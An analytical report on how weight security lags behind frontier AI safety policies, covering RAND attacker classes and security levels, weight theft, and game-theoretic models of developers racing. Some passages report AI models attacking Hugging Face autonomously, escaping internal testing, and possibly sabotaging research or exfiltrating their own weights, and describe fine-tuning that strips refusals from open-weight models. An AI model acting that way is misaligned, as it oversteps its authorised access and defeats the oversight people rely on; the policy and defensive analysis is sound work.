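# Information Security as a Bottleneck on the Safe Deployment of Dangerous AI Models

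## Background: model weights, safety policies and security levels

Many of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have published rules for handling models that could do severe harm, for example by helping a beginner make a biological weapon. The rules call for safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, and nearly all of them include information security strong enough to keep thieves from copying the model. Such security can take years to build, and the dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner. The *security gap* is the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the point when the security it requires is in place. During the gap, a company can either wait, and perhaps fall behind rivals that do not, or continue with a dangerous model that is less secure than its own rules require. Information security can therefore be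 a bottleneck on the safe deployment of powerful AI.

### What a thief gains

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers. During training, the developer runs large amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve its output. The finished numbers are the *model weights*, and they hold what the model has learned. Producing them is expensive for a *frontier developer*, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

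Both figures are old, but the difference between them shows why theft is attractive. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of data collection, research and training, and pays only for the computers that run the model. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, put the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars at least. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, though RAND thought an attacker might work this out from the weights.

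A developer's secrets include its research methods as well as its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares stolen weights with stolen research methods, which could help a rival build many future models. A rival needs chips, data and engineers to use those methods, whereas a weight file gives its holder a working model immediately.

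The theft also undoes most of the developer's other safeguards. A developer that offers a model through its own servers can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. These safeguards run on the developer's computers, so they don't come with the stolen file. NTIA, a US government agency that studied models with published weights, observed that when someone runs a model on their own machines, others are less able to monitor misuse. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, does come with the file because its effects are stored in the weights, but whoever holds the weights can train it away.

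The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads a model can modify it as a thief could modify a stolen one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the early experiments. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred training examples to remove a model's safeguards, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless further training can weaken refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a later test in which OpenAI gave its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, additional training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%. The model kept its abilities on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of difficult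 science questions, which makes theft much more worrying than if the training had also degraded those abilities.

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive this treatment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less hidden knowledge to recover. This approach suits a narrow body of knowledge that ordinary users don't need. It is harder to see how it would work for hacking or AI research, where the dangerous skills are largely the same as the useful ones. Filters on inputs and outputs cannot stop someone from changing the weights, as *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out.

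A developer also cannot undo a leak. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary, notes that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a file that others have downloaded. In 2024, RAND counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

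### The if-then form of a safety policy

A *frontier safety policy* is a developer's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, explains that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y (which the policies usually call mitigations) must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if those safeguards are not ready. The level of ability that triggers the requirement is a *capability threshold*, which the primer calls a tripwire.

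The primer's example tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person through a weapons project well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a biological or other weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy a model with this ability only if even determined users would reliably fail to get such advice. Refusal training, misuse filters and monitoring serve this purpose. The developer may also store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

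Because the condition covers storage, a developer that finishes a model, tests it and only then finds that it has crossed the tripwire is already storing something it should not have. The primer therefore expects development to pause at the first warning signs, and it recommends a buffer so that the safeguards come into force when a model is near the tripwire. The tests are also imprecise, because most of them set tasks easier than the real one, such as answering questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails them probably could not coach anyone through a weapons project, but passing them does not show that a model could.

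People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on a rule of this kind, which was part of its appeal. The rule also helps developers plan their security work. A developer that expects to reach the tripwire in two years knows that its security has to be ready by then, and can hire and build accordingly.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, introduced the concept of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write policies of their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had written one. Eleven of the twelve policies covered weight security, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and only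 eight for halting development.

Differences in how the thresholds are worded sometimes matter. A model crossed Anthropic's threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon. It crossed OpenAI's if it gave a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a model could cross OpenAI's threshold even if a rival's model released after 2021 already offered the same help.

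### Why the danger starts before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that pre-launch testing, the focus of much early work on safety policies, is a poor fit for AI. Crash tests and drug trials come before sale because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may copy it, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or sending its own weights to outside computers.

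METR's essay also argues that a developer can end misuse by customers by taking a model off the market, and misuse by staff by no longer using it internally. But the risk of theft remains for as long as the weights exist, even if nobody trains or uses the model again.

Postponing a launch does not close the security gap. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation on a customer's own machines. Postponement removes the last two, which helps because every additional server and connection gives attackers another way in, but the model remains exposed in the other three. A developer could also delete the weights or store them on a disconnected drive, but then it could not use the model even for its own research. That is a lot to ask of a company that has paid for the model and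 is racing its competitors.

Events in 2026 supported METR's wider argument, although they did not involve stolen weights. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this and similar behaviour by Anthropic's models as escapes from internal testing.

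### Five classes of attacker

How good weight security needs to be depends on who is trying to defeat it. RAND's 2024 report therefore pairs a scale of attackers with a scale of defences. The authors interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and collected examples of past attacks. They sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes in their 2026 report, with these definitions:

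| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No tools or access in place | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
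| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The classes describe operations, so one government can appear in two of them. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A developer's risk of an OC5 attack therefore depends partly on how much a state wants its model, and states will presumably want more capable models more.

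OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders. An insider is a person or AI system with authorised access that could steal or sabotage, though RAND had employees in mind. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate but may already be able to reach the weights. RAND grouped the two because a solid defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

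RAND counted 38 routes these attackers could take to the weights and sorted them into nine groups. Four are familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code on the company's machines, using compromised passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance through a forgotten copy on a less protected server. A fifth group is specific to AI and includes *distillation*, in which an attacker trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without ever accessing the weight file. The other four are eavesdropping and other indirect access to closed networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting, bribing or extorting people.

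Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real systems. The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, and judged eight of the 38 to be probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company with a good defence against criminals may never have considered those eight. Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent software security does little against an engineer who has taken a bribe.

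### The five security levels

RAND's *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, each correspond to one attacker class. RAND generally placed each protective measure at the lowest level whose attackers could use the route the measure blocks. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

SL1 should stop amateurs and requires little more than a well-run office network. The company gives access to the weights only to the groups of staff who need it, logs each access, and requires a second proof of identity at login. SL2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. The company keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, protects them in storage with strong encryption, and has an outside firm try to break in before it considers the system secure. SL2 does not address threats from insiders, although RAND regards them as one of the biggest risks to a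 company at that level.

SL3 is meant to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders. The main change is that even authorised staff can no longer open and copy the weights file. They work either through software that lets them query or adjust the model but makes the weights hard to extract, or in a sealed-off room with no outside connection. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and employees with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

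SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. These attackers are likely to know of software flaws that nobody else has found, so RAND no longer trusts software alone for the critical protections. The weights sit in a physically separate system, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it, a form of *egress control*. The limit works because the files are so large, a terabyte or more for some models in 2024. In RAND's example, a cap of 5 percent of the weights' size per year would make a full copy take twenty years. But a thief can store each number less precisely and still have a decent model, or may need only part of the file. RAND therefore advises developers to assume an effective size of a tenth of the full size or less, which reduces the twenty years to two at most. SL4 also calls for four independent layers of security and for *confidential computing*, hardware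 that keeps data encrypted or isolated while in use and can prove which software is running.

SL5 is meant to protect against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND is more guarded about this level, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers, whereas systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" theirs. Under one of RAND's two storage options, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, and no more than 50 gigabytes in total may leave it each month. Nobody may work on the system alone, however trusted they are, and the number of independent security layers rises to eight. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5.

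All of this is structured expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also suspected that its estimates were too favorable to defenders, because many national security experts said that most of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. It offered the lists of measures as a guide for security teams and explicitly not as a certification standard. A developer that has implemented every SL3 measure therefore has good reason to think, but cannot prove, that it can keep out a criminal gang.

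## How late security becomes pressure to break a commitment

In his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, given at the Paris AI Security Forum on 9 February 2025, METR's policy director Christopher Painter explained why developers may find if-then commitments hard to keep.

### Painter's argument

Suppose a developer's model crosses a dangerous capability threshold before the developer has the security its own policy requires. Another developer, perhaps in another country, has also crossed that threshold, so the danger exists whether or not the first developer stops. Stopping might even make things worse if it leaves the most capable models with less careful developers. The first developer concludes that it has to continue. This would be a *defection*, which means going past a capability threshold without the safeguards that one's own policy requires.

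Security researchers have little control over when a model gains the dangerous ability or what rivals do, but they can affect whether the security is ready in time. If it is, the developer doesn't have to choose between keeping its promise and keeping up with rivals. Painter therefore told his audience that faster security research and implementation would help developers avoid that choice.

Painter said that late safeguards create only part of the pressure. For the most dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research, a developer may need both security and good evidence that it can control the model, and he doubted that anyone could yet provide that evidence. A company with perfect security but no such evidence would still face the same choice.

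Security takes staff as well as time. Painter had heard from companies with fewer than 30 employees that had reached the frontier of AI research. One person told him that meeting the security requirements might mean halting the company's research and moving the whole team onto security.

An audience member asked how likely developers were to excuse their own defections by pointing to someone else's. Painter declined to give a number, but thought it "very likely" that some would at least be tempted.

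The pressure had appeared within about a year. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic also turned some of its demanding security measures, including RAND's SL4, into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not lower any safeguard it already had. So Anthropic revised the promise instead of openly breaking it, for much the reason Painter had predicted. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), citing a TIME article, reports that Painter, who had reviewed a draft, said Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods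 for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

This kind of revision also weakens one of the main benefits of a safety policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he wanted policies to act as "forcing functions" that would make companies work urgently on safeguards. Painter had seen executives hire more people to work on security once they understood that missing security could delay their next model. But executives who expect to rewrite the rule have less reason to hire early, which makes the security more likely to be late.

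### When waiting costs the lead

Let *c* be the date when a dangerous capability arrives and *s* the date when the security it requires is in force, which depends on when the developer starts building the security and how long the work takes. The security gap is *s* − *c*, or zero if the security comes first. Let *L* be the developer's *lead*, the number of months it is ahead of the nearest rival that would not wait for the security. If the gap is longer than *L*, the rival overtakes the developer while it waits.

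Take a developer with a lead of six months that starts building its security in January 2027. All the dates here are invented.

| Capability arrives | Build time | Security in force | Gap | Position after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 30 months | July 2029 | 18 months | 12 months behind |
| January 2028 | 15 months | April 2028 | 3 months | 3 months ahead |
| July 2027 | 15 months | April 2028 | 9 months | 3 months behind |

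Halving the build time shortens the wait enough to fit within the developer's lead. But if the capability then arrives six months sooner than expected, the wait exceeds the lead again, so faster AI progress can cancel a large improvement in security engineering. Starting earlier would help as much as building faster. In the last case, starting three months sooner, in October 2026, would cut the gap to six months, the length of the lead.

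A developer has to start building before it knows *c*. Suppose it thinks the capability is equally likely to arrive in any month of 2027 or 2028. With a 30-month build, the gap exceeds six months in all 24 cases. With a 15-month build, the gap exceeds six months only in the nine cases where the capability arrives before October 2027. The faster build lowers the chance of losing the lead from 100 percent to 37.5 percent. Speeding up security can be well worth the money even though it sometimes fails to preserve the lead.

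Real leads are hard to measure. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. The second estimate is more useful to a developer deciding whether to halt. It implies that a developer could halt for nine months without being caught, but not for 18. But both estimates compare countries, and a company's lead may be much shorter than its country's because a domestic competitor may be only weeks behind.

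Waiting also uses up a developer's lead. If a developer with a six-month lead waits three months at one threshold, it has three months left when it reaches the next, and a four-month wait there would put it behind. Gan's model similarly limits the delay at every stage of development, because a rival could overtake at any of them. Safety policies have several thresholds, and the later ones require the security that takes longest to build, so a developer could honour its policy at the first threshold and still not have enough time to honour it at the second.

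On the other hand, a pause may set a developer back less than its length suggests, because the developer's computing power keeps growing during it. In Gan's scenario, it quadruples in a year. A developer that had planned to use half its computing power for capability research could start a year late and follow the same research path with only an eighth of what it then had. It could use the rest for safety work, or for research to make up some of the lost time. Its rivals' computing power would presumably be growing too, so it could not count on catching up completely.

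### A game between two developers

In the timing model, the rival never waits. In practice, a rival may be willing to wait if it expects others to wait too, so each developer has to guess what the others will do. A simple game shows how the cost of security affects this guess.

Two developers have each reached a capability threshold without the required security. Each can wait for the security or proceed without it. Waiting costs a developer *k*, which covers delayed products and the work of building the security, and which grows with the length of the gap. The payoffs, again invented, are those of the developer choosing between the rows:

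| | Rival waits | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 10 − *k* | 4 − *k* |
| **Developer proceeds** | 9 | 5 |

The best outcome before costs is for both developers to wait. If only one proceeds, it wins customers but takes on the risk of holding an insecure model, while the other loses its position and still faces the danger from that model.

Suppose security is slow and expensive, with *k* = 4. If the rival waits, the developer gets 6 by waiting and 9 by proceeding. If the rival proceeds, the developer gets 0 by waiting and 5 by proceeding. The developer does better by proceeding in either case, and so does the rival. Both therefore proceed and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)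 uses the same term for the real developers' situation.

If *k* falls to 0.5, waiting yields 9.5 when the rival waits, while proceeding still yields 9, so neither developer has a reason to proceed once both are waiting. But when the rival proceeds, waiting yields only 3.5 and proceeding yields 5, so both proceeding is also stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag, but only if they trust the other to join in.

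If *p* is the probability that the rival waits, a developer does better by waiting when *p* is greater than (1 + *k*)/2. At *k* = 0.5, it has to be more than 75 percent sure that its rival will wait. At *k* = 1, a developer that is certain its rival will wait is indifferent between waiting and proceeding, and above 1 it does better by proceeding. Even if security cost nothing and took no time (*k* = 0), the developer would need to be more than 50 percent sure, because waiting alone is worse than proceeding together. Making security less expensive and faster can therefore make cooperation possible in this game, but can't guarantee it.

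Something else has to change the remaining payoffs or create the trust. A government could fine a developer for proceeding without the required security. The fine has to exceed 1 + *k* for waiting to be the better choice whatever the rival does. That means more than 5 when security is expensive and more than 1.5 when it is cheap, so cheaper security also makes a rule easier to enforce. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) states more generally that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but the reverse does not hold.

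Invented numbers can be chosen to support almost any conclusion, so the pattern needs checking in a more careful economic model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparation, advances at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm is ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In this model, pacing means advancing no faster than the threshold.

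In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per period is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. Firms that start tied can sustain cooperation on pacing only if λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing course alone, until λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α. With the paper's illustrative values of α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half of top speed (*g* = 0.5), and 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at nine tenths (*g* = 0.9). At a risk of 0.15, pacing cannot last in the first case, while either pacing or racing can last in the second.

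Faster safety progress has this effect because a firm that paces gives up less growth, much as a lower *k* reduces what a firm loses by waiting. If the risk is constant, fast enough safety progress rules out racing. But Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk starts at zero and rises in proportion to capability's lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Rising risk seems more realistic, since a model slightly past a threshold is probably less dangerous than one far past it.

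A firm that cares only about profit would refuse to slow down alone even if doing so reduced its profit only slightly. In one of their examples, where the rival always races, a leading firm that paces until the rival catches up and then resumes racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, because each firm keeps its newest AI models internal for a while. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before anyone responds, and for some levels of risk a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. A developer deciding whether to wait for security faces the same problem, because it cannot see whether its rival's unreleased model has already crossed the threshold.

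There are two reasons to be careful about applying this model to weight security. In the model, a disaster harms both firms equally, but a theft might ruin one developer and benefit another. The model's safety threshold also advances at no cost to either firm, while developers have to pay for much of their own security.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models developers who choose how much to spend on safety while competing for a commercial prize that depends on who reaches the frontier and when. The baseline race carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Requiring every developer to devote a quarter of its resources to safety lowers the risk to 53.6 percent, while full coordination lowers it to 4.1 percent. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than nine tenths of the gap between racing and coordination. The exact figures depend on a speculative calibration,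 but the comparison suggests that better safeguards would leave most of the danger in place if developers kept racing to be first.

There is also some evidence about how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the decisions of 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

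The researchers found no significant difference in how often players chose safe development between the groups with a maximum risk of 60 and 90 percent, though they had expected safe choices to be more common at the higher risk. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis, the strongest predictor was the opponent's previous choice, with players more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent did. Players also chose it more often when behind than when ahead, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

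This fits Painter's account of developers who defect because someone else has. It is weak evidence, though, since the researchers had not planned this analysis and the players were not running companies. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a stolen AI model could endanger the public.

### What "forced" means

Nobody compels a company to train or run a dangerous model, though people who describe this pressure often write as if developers had no choice. A company could stop at the threshold, keep selling its older models and accept that it will fall behind. A developer that says competition forces it to continue means that it considers this alternative worse.

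Events in the summer of 2026 showed that developers can pause training despite competition, at least for a short time. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, and that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so falling behind would have been especially awkward. These pauses are much weaker evidence that developers could wait out a gap of 18 months, because a pause of a few weeks fits comfortably within most estimates of a lead.

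Part of the pressure comes from the developers' own decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors and suppliers in deals that large are counting on fast growth. A company with such commitments may be unable to afford a long wait, but it chose to take them on.

If "worse" just means less profitable, a developer that breaks its safety promise is putting its business first, and the public has no reason to excuse it. The more serious defence is that the world would be more dangerous if this developer waited and a rival took the lead than if the developer went ahead with inadequate security.

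Anthropic has stated a version of this premise more openly than most. According to GovAI, the company argued when it revised its policy that falling behind could itself be bad for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, so he thinks the company has a choice.

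The premise holds only if several things are true. The rival must be willing to continue regardless of what the developer does, and it must catch up before the developer's security is ready. Its lead must also be more dangerous than an insecure model in the developer's hands. If the developer says it will use its position to make the whole industry safer, the gain in safety must be greater than the loss from speeding up the race.

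Whether rivals would go on regardless is the most disputed part. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together. Many of the signatories were senior and knew their companies' situation well. But a willingness to slow down together is also evidence that rivals' behaviour isn't fixed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace by September. Endorsing a slower pace is easy, though, and a company could do so while hoping that someone else slows down first.

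In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks a pause would gain time and show China that the US is serious about an agreement. He would have development resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei treats the rival's determination as a reason not to stop, whereas Lifland wants to test it by stopping. If the rival responds, the pause has started the cooperation required in the stag hunt. If it doesn't, the leader has lost part of its lead in finding out, so the test is much less risky with a lead of a year than with one of a few weeks.

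The case for staying ahead of a rival depends on who the rival is. It is fairly strong if the rival is a government that would use AI to attack or oppress people. It is much weaker if the rival is a company in the same country with similar safeguards, though that may well be the competitor a developer worries about most day to day. Poor security also partly undermines the case, because the rival a developer fears may steal the model.

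Amodei believes that a leading company can influence its rivals by starting a "race to the top", in which they copy its good practices to compete for staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that a company that isn't leading can still have some of this influence. Both concessions weaken the case for breaking a security commitment in order to keep the lead. Losing first place harms safety less if a developer in second place can still set an example, and a developer that breaks its own security rules to stay first sets a bad example.

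The premise could still be true. A developer could face a dangerous rival that would not stop, and have only a few months to complete years of security work. But it should have to show that it is in this situation. Outsiders will find it hard to tell a developer that breaks its commitment for safety from one that breaks it for money, because both will point to their competitors. Painter wanted developers in this position to say publicly that they were no longer managing the risk adequately, and he hoped that several such admissions would lead governments to impose the rules that no company could keep alone.

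## What security the policies call for and what developers have reached

Whether a developer faces the choice Painter described depends on how much security its policy requires and how much it has in place. Both are hard to establish. The policies use different scales, and companies publish few details of their defences, partly because the details would help attackers.

### What the policies require

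Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives the most detailed requirements. For each of four thresholds, Anthropic recommends safeguards for the whole industry and separately lists what it plans to do itself, regardless of what its rivals do.

If a model could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer be able to argue convincingly that theft of the weights would not make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over software updates and the outside applications staff use.

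The threshold for new kinds of weapon is higher. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists in the field. The need for their expertise is now the main obstacle to developing such a weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for these models.

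Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 for models that automate research in sensitive fields, though for now it tests only for AI research. A model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The threshold also applies if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a developer's effective computing power by nine in a year, so fitting two years of progress into one would multiply it by 81.

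At this threshold the developer also has to guard against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including its own chief executive. The remaining threshold concerns AI systems that could sabotage the work people rely on them for. For this threshold, Anthropic recommends code review, monitoring and restrictions on the systems, but does not set a security level for the model weights.

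The SL4 recommendation depends on who is likely to try to steal the weights. Anthropic would base the requirement on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Developers and states inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights, so an international agreement could partly substitute for security. Without an agreement, developers would have to plan for attackers that include the most capable states.

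Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattacks, although an earlier version of the policy covered cyber operations, according to METR. The omission matters because hacking is among the most worrying capabilities of Anthropic's models. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of a report Anthropic published that month, describes a large advance in offensive hacking in tests of Claude Mythos 5 before its release. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to invited users. It then publicly released Fable 5, which has the same weights but broader filters.

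Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would have Mythos 5, which is otherwise available only by invitation, because the filters would not come with the weights. The restriction on Mythos 5 is therefore only as strong as the security of the weights, but the policy has no threshold that requires stronger security based on the model's cyberattack capabilities.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly. AI Lab Watch, a site that scrutinises AI companies' safety practices, reports that DeepMind recommends security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on the threshold. SL4 is for models that automate AI research with essentially no human involvement, and SL3 is for models slightly below that. This leaves SL2 for misuse such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

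OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model past a High threshold needs "appropriate security controls" even during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is Critical in self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

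When AI Lab Watch reviewed the framework, OpenAI had written a security standard for High models and promised one for Critical models later. The High standard didn't say which attackers it was meant to stop. AI Lab Watch thought its themes sounded like SL2 or slightly better but found the wording too vague to be sure. The Critical standard had become a practical matter by August 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

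The table compares the three companies. The entries for DeepMind and OpenAI come from 2025 versions of their policies.

| Dangerous capability | Anthropic's recommendation to the industry | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | About SL2 | High standard |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | About SL4 | No separate threshold | Critical standard |
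| Cyberattacks | No threshold | About SL2 | High or Critical standard |
| Automated AI research | About SL4 | About SL3, then SL4 | High or Critical standard |

Anthropic's own plans are less demanding than its recommendations. For both kinds of weapon, it promises protections at least as strong as *ASL-3* (AI Safety Level 3), its existing set of filters, access controls and security measures. For automated research, it promises "moonshot" security research projects but doesn't commit to any particular level of security.

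Most of these requirements are hard for an outsider to verify. DeepMind's are the easiest to test because they name a RAND level, but AI Lab Watch notes that DeepMind repeatedly calls them recommendations and has no mechanism for holding itself to them. The phrase "roughly in line with" SL4 is open to interpretation. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good mitigation. It thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

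The thresholds are also hard to test. Anthropic has an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, that is stronger than its public ones. Axios quotes the company as saying it is less confident in its assessment of this model than it was in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. If a company can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, it doesn't know whether stronger security is overdue. OpenAI's sign of faster progress shows up only after several months, during which thieves could have taken the model responsible for it.

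### Whether SL4 would be enough

RAND reserves SL5 for security against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic wants a developer that has automated AI research to show that stealing its weights would not make even teams backed by top-tier states more dangerous. A model that could replace a leading company's entire research staff would surely be a top priority for several governments. Anthropic's aim therefore seems to require SL5, one level above the security it recommends.

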